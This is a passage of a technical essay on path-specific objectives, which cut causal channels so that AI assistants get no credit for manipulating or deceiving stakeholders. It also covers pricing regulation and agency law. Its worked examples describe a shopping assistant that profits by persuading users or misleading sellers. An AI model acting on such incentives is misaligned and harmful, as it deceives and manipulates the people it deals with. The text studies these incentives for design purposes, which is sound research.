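In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, T bets on a number that only S knows, and S's payoff depends only on T's bet. With the arrow removed, S's actions had no effect on its score, so it learned nothing. They note that a system that gets no credit for influencing someone's decision has no reason to deceive them, but also no reason to teach, persuade or coordinate with them. Their automatic check for deception did better because it rejected only the deceptive policies.

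### A delicate state for each stakeholder

The natural way to extend this to several stakeholders is to give each one a delicate state and hold all the protected states at their default values. This extension and the examples below are illustrations, not published results.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a home security assistant, which sends Alice either a plain report or an alarming one. An alarming report worries Alice, and Bob worries whenever Alice does. The assistant's utility is the number of times they open its app. They open it 10 times after a plain report. An alarming report is tedious, which lowers the count by 2, but Alice's worry raises it by 3 and Bob's worry raises it by 4. The default is a plain report, which leaves both calm.

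| Arrow cut in the objective | Plain report | Alarming report | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | Alarming |
| From Alice's worry to the utility | 10 | 12 | Alarming |
| From the report to Alice's worry | 10 | 8 | Plain |
| From Alice's worry to Bob's worry | 10 | 11 | Alarming |

Cutting the arrow from Alice's worry to the utility removes only the 3 points that the assistant gains from her directly. The assistant still has a control incentive on her worry, because it worries Bob by worrying her. Cutting the arrow into Alice's worry instead removes the control incentive on both her worry and Bob's, since his depends on hers.

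If Alice's state affected nothing except the utility, the two cuts would be equivalent. When it has other effects, cutting the path into her state protects her more fully but also stops the objective from counting some good influence. For example, an assistant with this cut would have no reason to reassure Alice for Bob's sake.

The designer also has to remove indirect causal paths into a delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into that state from the rest of the world as well as those from the system's actions. Otherwise the assistant could still gain by worrying Alice through something else it controls, such as by making the lights flicker.

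### Routes through another party's decision

Now suppose that Bob's worry depends on whether Alice decides to tell him about the report. The path from the report to Bob's worry then runs through Alice's decision and need not pass through her own worry. She might calmly tell him about an alarming report because she thinks he should know, so holding her worry fixed would leave this path open.

One solution is to cut the arrow from the report to Alice's decision, as Sahbane and colleagues did with S and T. The assistant then gets no credit for anything Alice does in response to its report, including calling a locksmith. A narrower solution is to cut only the arrow from Alice's decision to Bob's worry. The objective then sets Bob's worry to what it would have been if Alice had received the default report, and the assistant still gets credit for the locksmith. A separate question is whose channels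 to cut, including whether Bob should have this protection when Alice wants the assistant's help in persuading him.

Either way, the designer has to predict what Alice would have done after the default report, which depends on her decision rule. Suppose the designer makes the narrower cut and the assistant's utility has the numbers from model A, with alarming reports replacing polarising posts and Bob's worry replacing the user's agitation.

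| Alice's rule | Bob's state after the default report | Score of a plain report | Score of an alarming report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Bob about alarming reports only | Calm | 10 | 8 |
| Tell Bob about every report | Worried | 6 | 14 |

The assistant sends plain reports under the first rule and alarming ones under the second, even though the diagram, utilities, default action and cut are the same.

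An equilibrium may not determine which rule to use. If the assistant always sends alarming reports, Alice never receives a plain one, so a Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict what she would do with it. This problem is probably common, because designers often choose a default action because the system wouldn't otherwise take it.

If Alice would clearly rather not bother Bob with a plain report, subgame perfection rules out the second rule. But if the reports also contain information that only the assistant has, such as whether somebody tried the back door, her response to a report she never gets depends on what she would infer from it. Refinements may then leave more than one equilibrium, as they did in the job market example.

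### Influence that survives the cut

The calculation above holds Alice's rule fixed while comparing the assistant's actions. If she adapts her rule to the assistant's overall policy, the assistant can still benefit from influencing Bob through its predictability.

Suppose Alice learns to tell Bob about every report when the assistant's reports are usually alarming, and only about the alarming ones when its reports are usually plain. A developer trains one assistant of each kind, lets Alice get used to each, and computes each one's path-specific score using the rule she has learned for it. The alarming assistant scores 14 and the plain one scores 10, so the developer keeps the alarming one. The objective gives no single report credit for worrying Bob, but his worry still affects the score through the baseline, because Alice's rule has changed.

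To remove this route, the designer would have to compute the baseline with the rule Alice would follow if she knew the assistant always sent plain reports. In the mechanised graph, this means cutting the arrow from the assistant's decision rule to Alice's when computing the objective. The alarming assistant would then score 8 and lose the comparison. But the designer would need to predict how Alice would behave with an assistant she may never have used, which is harder than predicting her response to a single report under her current rule.

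## Changing the game instead of the system's objective

A path-specific objective changes how one system scores its actions. Other parties notice only if the system starts to behave differently. A regulator or designer can instead remove a link from the world, for example by banning a use of information. Everyone can see such a change before choosing a policy, so anyone may choose a different policy in response.

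### The home insurance market

Hammond and colleagues analyse a real proposal of this kind. British home insurers used to attract customers with a low first-year price and then charge more on renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, proposed to ban different prices for new and existing customers. It expected that fewer people would switch, that prices would rise for people who switch and fall for people who renew, and that customers would gain on average.

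The model has two firms and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. There is a 60% chance that the current insurer is the first firm, a figure chosen for the example. There is a 72% chance that the customer is savvy and can switch at a cost of £38 in time and effort. Otherwise the customer is inert and never switches. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer, who can also choose to go uninsured. The firms set their prices simultaneously, knowing which of them is the current insurer but not whether the customer is savvy.

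Without the ban, the rival offers new customers a price of £206, the lowest it can charge without a loss. Switching would cost a savvy customer £244 in total, so the current insurer can charge £244 and keep everyone, for a profit of £38 per customer. If it charged £296 instead, it would earn £90 from each customer it kept, but it would keep only the inert 28%, for an average of £25.20 across all customers. The presence of savvy customers therefore keeps the price down for inert ones, and every customer gets a utility of 296 − 244 = 52.

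The ban deletes the arrows from the customer's current insurer to the two prices. Hammond and colleagues also consider combining it with free switching.

| | No ban | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 (first firm), £250 (second firm) | £224 |
| Price for existing customers | £244 | £288 (first firm), £250 (second firm) | £224 |
| Customer's expected utility | 52 | 23.12 | 72 |

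(The prices in the middle column actually imply 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = 23.2.)

If the firms had responded to the ban by offering everyone the price they used to charge new customers, the customer's utility would have risen to 90. But under the ban, a firm that cuts its price to attract the rival's customers has to give its own customers the same discount, including those who would never have left. Firms therefore compete less for new customers, and that competition had kept renewal prices down.

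The FCA's first prediction holds in the model. Switching falls from 36% to 21.6%, averaged over the ways indifferent customers might choose. People who switch pay £250 instead of £206, also as expected. But people who renew also pay more, and customers are worse off on average.

### Checking the equilibrium

The prices of £288 and £250 are not an exact equilibrium. They leave the first firm's savvy customers indifferent about switching. If those customers stay, the second firm gains nothing from its low price and would do better to charge £295. If they leave, the first firm would do better to charge £287 and keep them.

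The price of £224 has a similar problem. It makes sense only if inert customers still never switch, since otherwise competition would push the price down to about £206. But when some customers never compare offers and others always do, firms have to randomise their prices, a standard result that Tekdir (2026) restates in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*.

With free switching and one price for everyone, the first firm can earn 0.168 × £90 = £15.12 per customer in the market by charging its inert customers the full £296. Its inert customers and all the savvy ones together make up 88.8% of the market, so it would never accept a profit of less than 15.12/0.888, or about £17, on each sale. The £224 is therefore close to the lowest price it would ever charge. Using Tekdir's formula for the firms' combined profit, the customer's expected utility is

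$$90 - 90\left(0.168 + 0.832\times\frac{0.168}{0.888}\right) \approx 60.7.$$

The next table gives the customer's expected utility under each combination of rules when firms can randomise. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

| | Different prices allowed | One price for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs £38 | 52 | About 3 |
| Savvy customers switch free | About 47 | About 61 |

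The ban alone now looks even worse. In the equilibrium that produces the figure of 3, both firms charge £296 most of the time, and the second firm occasionally drops its price to between £249 and £258 to attract the first firm's savvy customers.

However, the ban helps when switching is free, because a low price can then win savvy customers from both firms. Inert customers make up only 19% of the people the first firm could sell to, compared with 28% when it sets a separate price for its existing customers, so the firm has more reason to compete. Free switching without the ban slightly hurts customers, because the current insurer can no longer keep everyone by charging £244 and often charges the full £296 instead.

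Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. It covers only one period, so it leaves out a firm's incentive to charge a customer less now to win them and more later. It also has only two firms, with identical costs and products.

The real ban took effect in January 2022, along with rules that made it easier to cancel automatic renewal. In the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found that the average gap between what existing and new home insurance customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17, but they found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices overall. In motor insurance, the reforms were associated with a fall of £6.63 per policy. These results give no sign of the large price rise that the model predicts for the ban alone. But they don't test that prediction directly,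 because the reforms were also meant to reduce switching costs.

### Changes that only some parties see

Everyone in the insurance market knew about the ban, but a designer can instead tell only some of the parties about a change. Mishra and colleagues analyse such cases by making the changes in sequence. Each agent chooses a policy when the game includes only the changes that agent knows about. The analyst then fixes that policy, makes the next changes and lets the remaining agents choose. If two agents know about different changes, the analyst can undo the first agent's change before making the second's. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a sequence exists for every combination of changes and agents who know about them.

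They use this method for mechanism design, which means changing a game so that its outcome meets a specification. In one example, a sadistic designer wants two prisoners, Alice and Bob, to spend as long as possible in jail. The table lists Alice's payoff first, then Bob's, and each year in jail counts as −1.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

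Each prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and they serve four years in total. The designer now cancels the sentences for mutual cooperation but tells only Alice. In the game she sees, mutual cooperation is a second equilibrium, because she would go free whether she cooperated or defected against a cooperating Bob. Bob sees the original game and still defects. If Alice is equally likely to follow either equilibrium, the expected total is

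$$\tfrac12\times 5+\tfrac12\times 4=4.5\ \text{years}.$$

Alice's expected sentence rises from 2 years to 3.5, and Bob's falls from 2 to 1. The offer of a reward hurts her because Bob doesn't know about it. If he did, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium, and they could go free.

But the designer's plan depends on a weak equilibrium. In the game Alice sees, cooperating is never better than defecting and is worse if Bob defects. Trembling-hand perfection would rule out this equilibrium, and Alice would defect as before.

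### Hiding information in the job market

A specification can also concern the diagram itself. Mishra and colleagues consider a requirement that the firm's hiring rule not depend on the worker's rule for going to university. One way to meet it is to hide education from the firm, which removes the arrow from education to hiring. Whether this helps workers depends on the population, as the payoffs in the earlier job market example show.

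If half of all workers are hard-working, a firm that can't see education hires everyone, so nobody goes to university. Workers then get a payoff of 5, the same as in their best equilibrium when the firm can see education.

Now suppose that only a quarter of workers are hard-working. A firm that can't see education expects −0.75 from hiring and −0.25 from rejecting, so it rejects everyone and all workers get 0. If the firm can see education, there is an equilibrium in which all hard-working workers and two-thirds of lazy workers go to university, and the firm hires 40% of graduates and nobody else. Hard-working workers expect 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, and lazy workers expect 0. Compared with this equilibrium, hiding education makes hard-working workers worse off and leaves lazy workers with the same expected payoff.

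The change meets the specification in both populations, so meeting a requirement about the graph doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Mishra and colleagues also define an "incentive invariant" change as one that preserves which decision rules and probability tables are relevant to which decision rules. Such a change doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the decision rules themselves can still change.

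A specification about outcomes can offer more protection. In another example, Mishra and colleagues require every equilibrium after a change to give a worker at least as high a chance of getting a job as any equilibrium before it. Making everyone hard-working would meet this requirement, since the firm would always hire, but they point out that a government probably couldn't do this.

### Steering a team through one agent

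Other parties' adaptation can also be useful. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide a single agent in a team and rely on the others to adapt to it.

They illustrate the idea with two companies whose robots share a warehouse. Each company can organise the space efficiently or move items quickly. Each gets 9 if both choose space and 5 if both choose speed. If they choose differently, the one that chooses speed gets 6 and the other gets 3. There are two equilibria, one where both choose space and one where both choose speed. If a designer gets the first company to choose space, the second does better by choosing space too, since it gets 9 instead of 6.

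The second company has to expect the change for this to work. A game that Mishra and colleagues use to illustrate commitment makes the same point. The leader gets 2 in the only equilibrium, but 3 by openly committing to an action that would otherwise be worse for it, because the follower then changes its own action. If the leader keeps the commitment secret, the follower doesn't adapt and the leader gets only 1. (The paper gives 2, but its payoff table implies 1.)

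Liu and colleagues use MAIDs to compare an unguided team with one that has a guided agent. In the unguided team, each agent's best rule depends on the others' rules, so the graph of strategic relevance has a cycle. In their diagram of the guided team, the cycle disappears, which suggests that agents could learn separately, without centralised training. Removing the cycle seems to require that the guidance determine the guided agent's choice whatever the others do, which is doubtful when part of its reward still depends on them.

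In the experiments, the guided agent received an extra reward for a chosen behaviour, and an added neural network module helped it combine this behaviour with the team's task. In one task, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, and the guided agent was rewarded for approaching a particular one. The other task was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The guided player learned a convention, such as warning teammates before they discard a valuable 5.

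Liu and colleagues trained each system five times and plotted the average scores. With one guided agent, teams whose members learned separately did about as well as teams trained centrally, and sometimes better in Hanabi. Guiding every agent gave similar task scores, but on average the agents followed the convention less closely than a single guided agent did. The method also improved scores in four-player Hanabi.

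When the players' estimates of their cards were noisy in both training and testing, the guided team kept its advantage. But when a tenth as much noise appeared only in testing, the guided player followed the convention no better than an unguided one.

Liu and colleagues also prove that at least one intervention on a single agent will not reduce the probability of the desired outcome. This guarantee is weak because doing nothing satisfies it. Their agents share the goal of completing the task, so none of them gains by exploiting the guided agent's predictability, but an insurer or a rival's negotiating assistant might.

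### When removing a link protects someone

The insurance and job market examples show that removing a link to protect someone can leave them worse off once other parties adapt. The link may have made firms compete for a customer, or let an employer recognise a good applicant.

This kind of harm can't occur if no other party changes its decision rule, or if the changes don't affect the protected person's utility. The designer can establish this from a mechanised graph when no chain of arrows runs from the change, through another party's decision rule, to that person's utility. The designer then only has to consider the direct effect of losing the link, which could still be bad if the person was using it.

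If there is such a chain, the designer has to work out how the other parties would respond. Their responses can be harmless or even helpful, as when the firm that can't see education hires everyone, or when savvy customers can switch for free and the pricing ban makes insurers compete harder.

Other pricing research also finds that the result depends on details like these. Tekdir reports an earlier finding about letting two firms charge more to customers who never compare offers. This harms consumers when the firms have similar numbers of such customers, but helps them when the numbers are very unequal and demand has a suitable shape. *Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) studies a firm whose markets strongly affect demand in one another. Banning price discrimination always hurts such a firm, but it can help or hurt consumers, depending on whether those willing to pay more also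 occupy particular positions in the network.

A rule may also fail to benefit everyone it protects. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) considers a seller that can set individual prices but must offer the same distribution of prices to each protected group. Consumers who place a moderate value on the product gain from the rule. Those who value it most lose their surplus to the seller, and some who value it least can no longer buy it, even though they would pay more than it costs to supply.

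## Which stakeholders' channels to cut when interests conflict

Cutting a channel from a system's objective can protect some stakeholders at the expense of others, just as a pricing rule can protect some consumers at the expense of others. Suppose a system could gain by influencing either of two parties. If its designer removes the credit for influencing one of them, influencing the other may become the system's best option. The designer has to decide whose channels to cut, and the two parties may disagree about that decision.

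### A shopping assistant

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. A shopping assistant deals with a user and an independent seller and maximises the sum of their payoffs. It can inform the user about a product, persuade the user to want a more expensive one, or mislead the seller into thinking demand is weak, so that the seller lowers the price. The table lists the user's payoff first, then the seller's.

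| Action | Direct effect | Through the user's preferences | Through the seller's beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Persuade | 1, 1 | −1, +6 | 0, 0 | 0, 7 |
| Mislead | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | +5, −2 | 7, −1 |

The default actions add nothing through either channel, so cutting a channel simply removes its column from the assistant's score.

| Channels cut | Inform | Persuade | Mislead | Assistant's choice | Actual payoffs |
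|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 6 | Persuade | 0, 7 |
| User's preferences | 4 | 2 | 6 | Mislead | 7, −1 |
| Seller's beliefs | 4 | 7 | 3 | Persuade | 0, 7 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 3 | Inform | 2, 2 |

Cutting the user's channel lowers the score for persuading from 7 to 2, but the assistant then misleads the seller instead of informing the user. The assistant informs the user only if the designer cuts both channels.

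A designer who tried the cuts one at a time could easily miss this. Protecting the seller alone changes nothing, because the assistant was going to persuade the user anyway, and protecting the user alone leaves the seller with −1. Displacement happens here because misleading is worth 6 in total and informing only 4. If misleading gained the user 2 instead of 5 through the seller's beliefs, it would be worth 3, and cutting the user's channel would be enough.

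Changing the weights on the two payoffs can't replace the cuts. If the user's payoff has weight w and the seller's has weight 1 − w, informing scores 2, persuading scores 7(1 − w) and misleading scores 8w − 1. For informing to win, it would need

$$7(1-w) \le 2 \;\Rightarrow\; w \ge \tfrac57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 8w-1 \le 2 \;\Rightarrow\; w \le \tfrac38,$$

and no weight satisfies both conditions.

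Informing also looks poor if only the payoffs matter. An assistant that tossed a coin between persuading and misleading would give the user 3.5 and the seller 3 on average, while informing gives each of them only 2. Anyone who thinks the assistant should inform must therefore believe that the payoffs omit something, such as the harm of being deceived or of having one's tastes changed for someone else's profit. Path-specific objectives are meant for such harms, which are hard to write into a reward.

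The user and the seller also disagree about the cuts, since each has a reason to ask for a cut to its own channel and oppose a cut to the other's. Cutting the user's channel benefits the user whether or not the seller's is cut. Cutting the seller's channel benefits the seller only if the user's is also cut, and otherwise makes no difference to the seller. A party whose own channel is cut gets 7 if the other's stays open, but only 2 if the designer cuts both.

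### An honest report

Suppose the assistant can also tell the seller about a defect in the product. Doing so gives payoffs of (0, 1) directly and (+4, +3) through the seller's beliefs, for a total of (4, 4). The second effect arises because the seller fixes the defect.

| Channels cut | Score of the report | Assistant's choice | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Report | 4, 4 |
| User's preferences | 8 | Report | 4, 4 |
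| Seller's beliefs | 1 | Persuade | 0, 7 |
| Both | 1 | Inform | 2, 2 |

Cutting both channels now leaves each party 2 worse off. The report and the lie both work through the seller's beliefs, so the cut removes the credit for both. Cutting only the seller's channel is worse for the user, since the assistant loses its reason to send the report and goes back to persuading. This cut, meant to protect the seller, causes a manipulation of the user that wouldn't otherwise happen.

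In this version, making no cuts works only if the weights are fairly even. Reporting scores 4 whatever the weights, but persuading scores higher if the user's weight is below 3/7, and misleading scores higher if it is above 5/8. If a seller ran the assistant and gave the seller's payoff 60% of the weight, the assistant would persuade, because persuading would score 4.2.

A narrower restriction would target only the lie, as the automatic check by Sahbane and colleagues does. If such a check ruled out misleading and the designer also cut the channel through the user's preferences, persuading would score 1, informing 2 and the report 4, for any weights. But the check has to start from a policy already known to be safe, and Sahbane and colleagues don't know how reliably the search moves from there to good safe policies. It also needs a standard of truth, which exists for claims about a defect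 but not for changes in somebody's taste in shoes.

No published proposal seems to settle which channels a designer should cut in a case like this, but a designer could draw on several rules from work on AI systems and from the law on people who act for others.

### Letting each party veto influence on itself

One rule would let each party decide whether the assistant gets credit for influencing it. This is attractive because people seem to have a special claim over their own beliefs and preferences. The rule also works in the original example. The user gains by vetoing this credit regardless of what the seller does. Given the user's veto, the seller gains by vetoing too, and the assistant then informs.

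The rule assumes that parties use their vetoes to protect themselves, but once the honest report is available, the seller can also use its veto to redirect the assistant's efforts towards the user. If the user hasn't vetoed, the seller can raise its payoff from 4 to 7 by refusing influence on its own beliefs, because the assistant then stops giving it useful reports of defects and persuades the user instead.

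The user can prevent this by vetoing first, since the seller would then lower its own payoff from 4 to 2 by vetoing too. The user never loses by vetoing in this example, so a careful user would do it and both would get 4. But many people never open a settings page, and the seller could profit from each of them. It would be safer to cut the channel through users' preferences by default and let users waive the protection.

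Agency law, which governs agents who act on a principal's behalf, treats consent similarly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must obtain the consent in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly. The consent must cover either a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

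This standard is higher than the one for an ordinary contract. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agreement can be binding even if it leaves terms open and one side withholds material information. Consent to disloyalty is more like consent to an intentional injury, which counts only if the person was actually willing to be injured. By that standard, a user might validly agree to let a music service broaden their tastes, but ticking a box marked "personalisation" would not permit the shopping assistant to talk them into more expensive products.

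Even informed consent leaves two difficulties. First, persuasion changes the person who later judges it, so a user who has come to love the expensive product may approve of what the assistant did. Asking beforehand avoids this, but people can't always foresee which new tastes they would be glad to have. Second, a veto over one's own beliefs affects other people. If the user has already used their own veto, the seller's refusal to hear about the defect leaves the user 2 worse off as well. It therefore seems easier to defend letting people veto attempts to change what they want than letting them veto true information that others need them to have.

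### Cutting wherever the state is delicate

A designer could ignore what the parties ask for and cut every channel that runs through a delicate state. This rule doesn't depend on whose side the assistant is on, but it assumes that the designer can tell which states are delicate without first taking a view on the parties' interests.

The user's preferences clearly qualify, since they are hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit. The seller's beliefs about demand are less obvious, because a designer can reward accuracy. If the designer left that channel open for this reason but added no such reward, the assistant in the original example would mislead the seller. A penalty of more than 2 for misleading the seller would prevent this. The rule is therefore incomplete unless it also requires designers to add such penalties when they leave a channel open.

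Farquhar and colleagues also allow for states that designers leave out of the reward because of the system's role, such as a state that another agent might use to measure performance. They compare this with asking judges to apply the law as it stands without considering the political consequences. A designer could use the same reasoning to cut the channel through a seller's public ratings, which other shoppers rely on, even though everyone agrees that ratings should be accurate. The reason for this cut is a division of responsibilities, not that ratings are delicate.

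Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of delicate states "a complicated ethical decision" and offer no rule for parties who disagree about it. As shown earlier, treating both states as delicate also makes each party lose 2 when the honest report is available.

### Choosing cuts by total welfare

It may seem natural to compare what the assistant would do under each set of cuts and choose the set with the best result. If "best" means the highest total payoff, this rule never favours a cut. Let a₀ be the action the assistant chooses without cuts and a_C its choice under a set of cuts C. Since a₀ maximises the total payoff U,

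$$U(a_C) \le U(a_0)\quad\text{for every } C.$$

In the original example, the total is 7 with no cuts, 6 with only the user's channel cut, 7 with only the seller's channel cut, and 4 with both cut. The rule recommends leaving the assistant free to persuade.

A designer could use a fuller measure of welfare that includes the harm h of manipulating either party, which the payoffs omit. Informing is then the best of the original three actions if h is greater than 3. But this rule requires the designer to know h, and cutting channels was supposed to make a reward that includes h unnecessary. A designer who knew h could subtract it from the assistant's utility and would not need to cut anything.

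However, the designer only needs to know whether h is above 3, not its exact value, to choose among the four sets of cuts. This rough judgement is also harder to exploit, because the designer makes it once, whereas a system can search through thousands of actions for errors in its reward. This may justify using welfare as a check on other rules. The designer would still have to predict what the assistant would do under each set of cuts and decide how to weigh one party's harm against another's.

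Some people would put fairness before the total. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI systems with many stakeholders, makes a case for randomness based on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a designer could protect only one of two parties with equal claims, a coin toss would give each the same chance. In the shopping example, tossing a coin to decide whose channel to cut gives average payoffs of 3.5 and 3, the same as the earlier coin toss between persuading and misleading. But someone is manipulated every time, and a lottery seems inappropriate when the designer could protect both.

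### Loyalty to principals

Agency law suggests a different reason to treat the parties unequally, which is that the assistant may be working for one of them. Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent must not represent an adverse party in dealings with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. The agent owes the other side no such loyalty. If the assistant works for the user, a rule modelled on this would cut the channel through the user's preferences and leave the one through the seller's open.

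*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries, meaning parties with a duty to act in someone else's best interests. Like a doctor's patients, users depend on expertise they can't check. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give an example in which a user asks an assistant to buy an item for under $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller. The user got what they asked for and may never hear about the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

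By this standard, the shopping assistant's objective is suspect because it includes the seller's payoff. But removing that payoff, which makes the assistant more loyal to the buyer, also gives it a stronger reason to deceive the seller. It now scores informing at 2, persuading at 0, the honest report at 4 and misleading at 7, so it misleads the seller even though an honest alternative would help both parties.

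*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies fiduciary duties to the companies that develop assistants. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect the company's judgement, or stop the activity if that is also impossible. In the shopping example, eliminating the conflict would mean dropping the seller's payoff, and one way to neutralise it would be to cut the channel through the user's preferences. Without the honest report, both lead the assistant to mislead the seller. Lange's account of what companies owe their users therefore can't be the only rule, though this isn't an objection to it.

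The assistant might instead have two principals. The Restatement requires an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction to deal fairly and in good faith with each, and to tell each that it also acts for the other. The agent must also disclose any facts that would reasonably affect either side's judgement, unless that side already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Misleading the seller would clearly breach these duties, and exploiting the user's preferences probably would too.

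But these duties also require the agent to tell the seller about the defect, whereas an assistant with both channels cut would give the report a score of 1 and choose to inform the user instead. According to the California Department of Real Estate, an agent's duties also include explaining what the agent has disclosed and advising the client about it, so that the client can make an informed decision. Loyalty can therefore require an agent to influence what a principal believes.

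A designer could keep the cuts and add a separate rule that the assistant must disclose material facts. The assistant would then send the report even though it gets no credit for the seller's response. But it would have no reason to make the report clear, and could mention the defect only on page 40. Rewarding the assistant for how well the seller understands the problem would fix this, but only by putting the seller's beliefs back into the objective.

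It can also be unclear who the principal is. DeMott discusses customers of the travel site Priceline, who bid for hotel rooms without knowing that the company accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and then kept the difference. They sued Priceline for disloyalty, a claim that depended on whether it was their agent at all. A marketplace that offers a free shopping assistant raises the same question.

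Lange answers this by looking at how the company designed the assistant. If the assistant presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it, the company has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest, whatever the terms of service say. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant gives sensitive advice, invites users to disclose a lot or is meant for long-term use. A regular user would probably qualify under this test, while a seller who deals with the assistant once would not. Lange acknowledges that legal scholars have objected to broader proposals of this kind, partly because calling platforms fiduciaries might crowd out stronger regulation.

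### Protecting third parties

Someone who isn't a principal still has legal protection against lies. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability*, agents are liable for wrongs they personally commit even if their principal is liable too. In one example, a bicycle's owner tells customers that a friend will help with the sale, and the friend falsely claims that the bicycle is made of a fictional metal. The owner is liable for the fraud. *Position of agent with regard to third parties*, guidance from Hong Kong's Estate Agents Authority, adds that an agent generally can't escape liability by pointing to the principal's instructions.

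Riedl and Desai give an economic reason for such rules. If principals could keep the benefits of what their agents do and disclaim the harm, third parties would stop dealing with agents. The same could happen to the shopping assistant. The honest report is worth 8 only because the seller believes it and fixes the defect. If sellers learned that the assistant lies, they might ignore its reports, and the two parties could then get at most 4 from an honest action, by informing. Users as a group therefore have a reason to protect sellers, although a single user making a single purchase still does best if the assistant lies.

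The legal protection is much narrower than a cut. It forbids false statements but generally leaves an agent free to argue, bargain and stay silent. A cut would leave a negotiating assistant with little reason to make a good argument. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for negotiating agents, combines several duties, such as keeping the principal's limit secret and making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. It reports candour separately from its measure of "faithful success", which covers loyalty, authority and confidentiality, so an agent could apparently lie and still count as faithful.

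If fiduciary duties exist because people can't protect themselves from a better-informed party, it seems arbitrary to limit those duties to principals. A small shop, for example, may know far less than an assistant that deals with thousands of shops. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where the people a system affects are not the ones who build, run, use or profit from it. A bystander has had no chance to read the terms, negotiate or leave.

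An assistant affects so many people that cutting the channels through all of them would leave it with little to do. Cutting them all would also protect people who don't deserve protection. For example, an assistant that screens calls for an elderly user has a good reason to convince a fraudster that there is no money to take.

A two-level rule seems more workable. The assistant would deceive nobody, except perhaps in a few cases like the fraudster's, and it would get no credit for changing the preferences of people who rely on it. In the shopping example, this combination leads to the honest report under any weights. The rule doesn't protect a third party from manipulation that involves no falsehood, such as wearing down a tired seller with repeated calls. Designers would have to address that separately.

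### Side effects that pass between parties

Side effects remain after a cut, and with several parties a cut can make them worse, because it hides harms as well as gains.

Suppose informing the user now causes a burst of enquiries, which the seller mistakes for lasting demand. The seller orders too much stock and loses 5. The assistant could inform the user more quietly, which would avoid the burst and give direct payoffs of (2, 1). An objective with both channels cut leaves out the loss from the seller's mistake, so the original method scores 4 and the quiet one scores 3. The assistant chooses the original method, and the seller ends up with −3 instead of 1.

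If the objective counted effects through the seller's beliefs, the original method would score −1 and the quiet one would be clearly better. But misleading the seller would then score 6 again. Replacing this cut with a check for deception avoids both problems in the example, since the assistant would count the seller's losses but couldn't gain from a lie. The check wouldn't help if the harm came from changing the user's preferences, because the designer can't test preferences for truth.

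Protecting each party separately also assumes that each one's state stays stable while the others change. A seller might sensibly ignore one customer with odd tastes, but not a thousand customers whose assistants all steered them to the same product. Designers would need to test for harm across the whole group, including people who never use the assistant. They would also need to allow for people adapting to the cuts, as the insurers in the earlier model did to the pricing ban.

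### Who decides

In practice, the developer chooses the objective and so decides which channels to cut. Lange's account gives a reason to be wary of this, because a company that profits from engagement has a conflict of interest whenever it makes decisions that affect its users, even if nobody has been harmed. Correcting the assistant's behaviour improves its answers but leaves the same company in charge of the next decision. The developer of the shopping assistant might sincerely believe that persuasion is harmless, but it also has a financial interest in that being true.

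Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design features affecting users, having outsiders review training and evaluation, and recording the reasons for decisions. These measures would also work well for deciding which channels to cut. A record of which channels a company considered, and why it left some open, would let a reviewer look for displacement. But these are duties a company owes to its users, and Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

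Some developers have published rules that limit their business customers. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in *Claude's Constitution Is an Excellent Guide for Humans Too*, bars operators from turning Claude against users and forbids manipulating users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency.

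These rules nearly cut the channel through the user's preferences, although they govern conduct rather than the causal paths counted in an objective. Riedl and Desai worry about the order of authority behind such rules. If a platform's hidden instructions outrank the user's, a shopping assistant could favour certain sellers without the user knowing.

Others would give the decision to society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers the claims of the assistant, the user, the developer and society together. It suggests settling these claims with principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. The principles can vary with local customs and the kind of activity. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argues that telling a system to follow intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are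 involved. Gabriel would align systems with the principles that fair processes produce, partly because these can be justified to the public. LaCroix also sees this as a question of governance, and wants affected communities to have continuing ways to contest how developers set objectives and evaluate systems.

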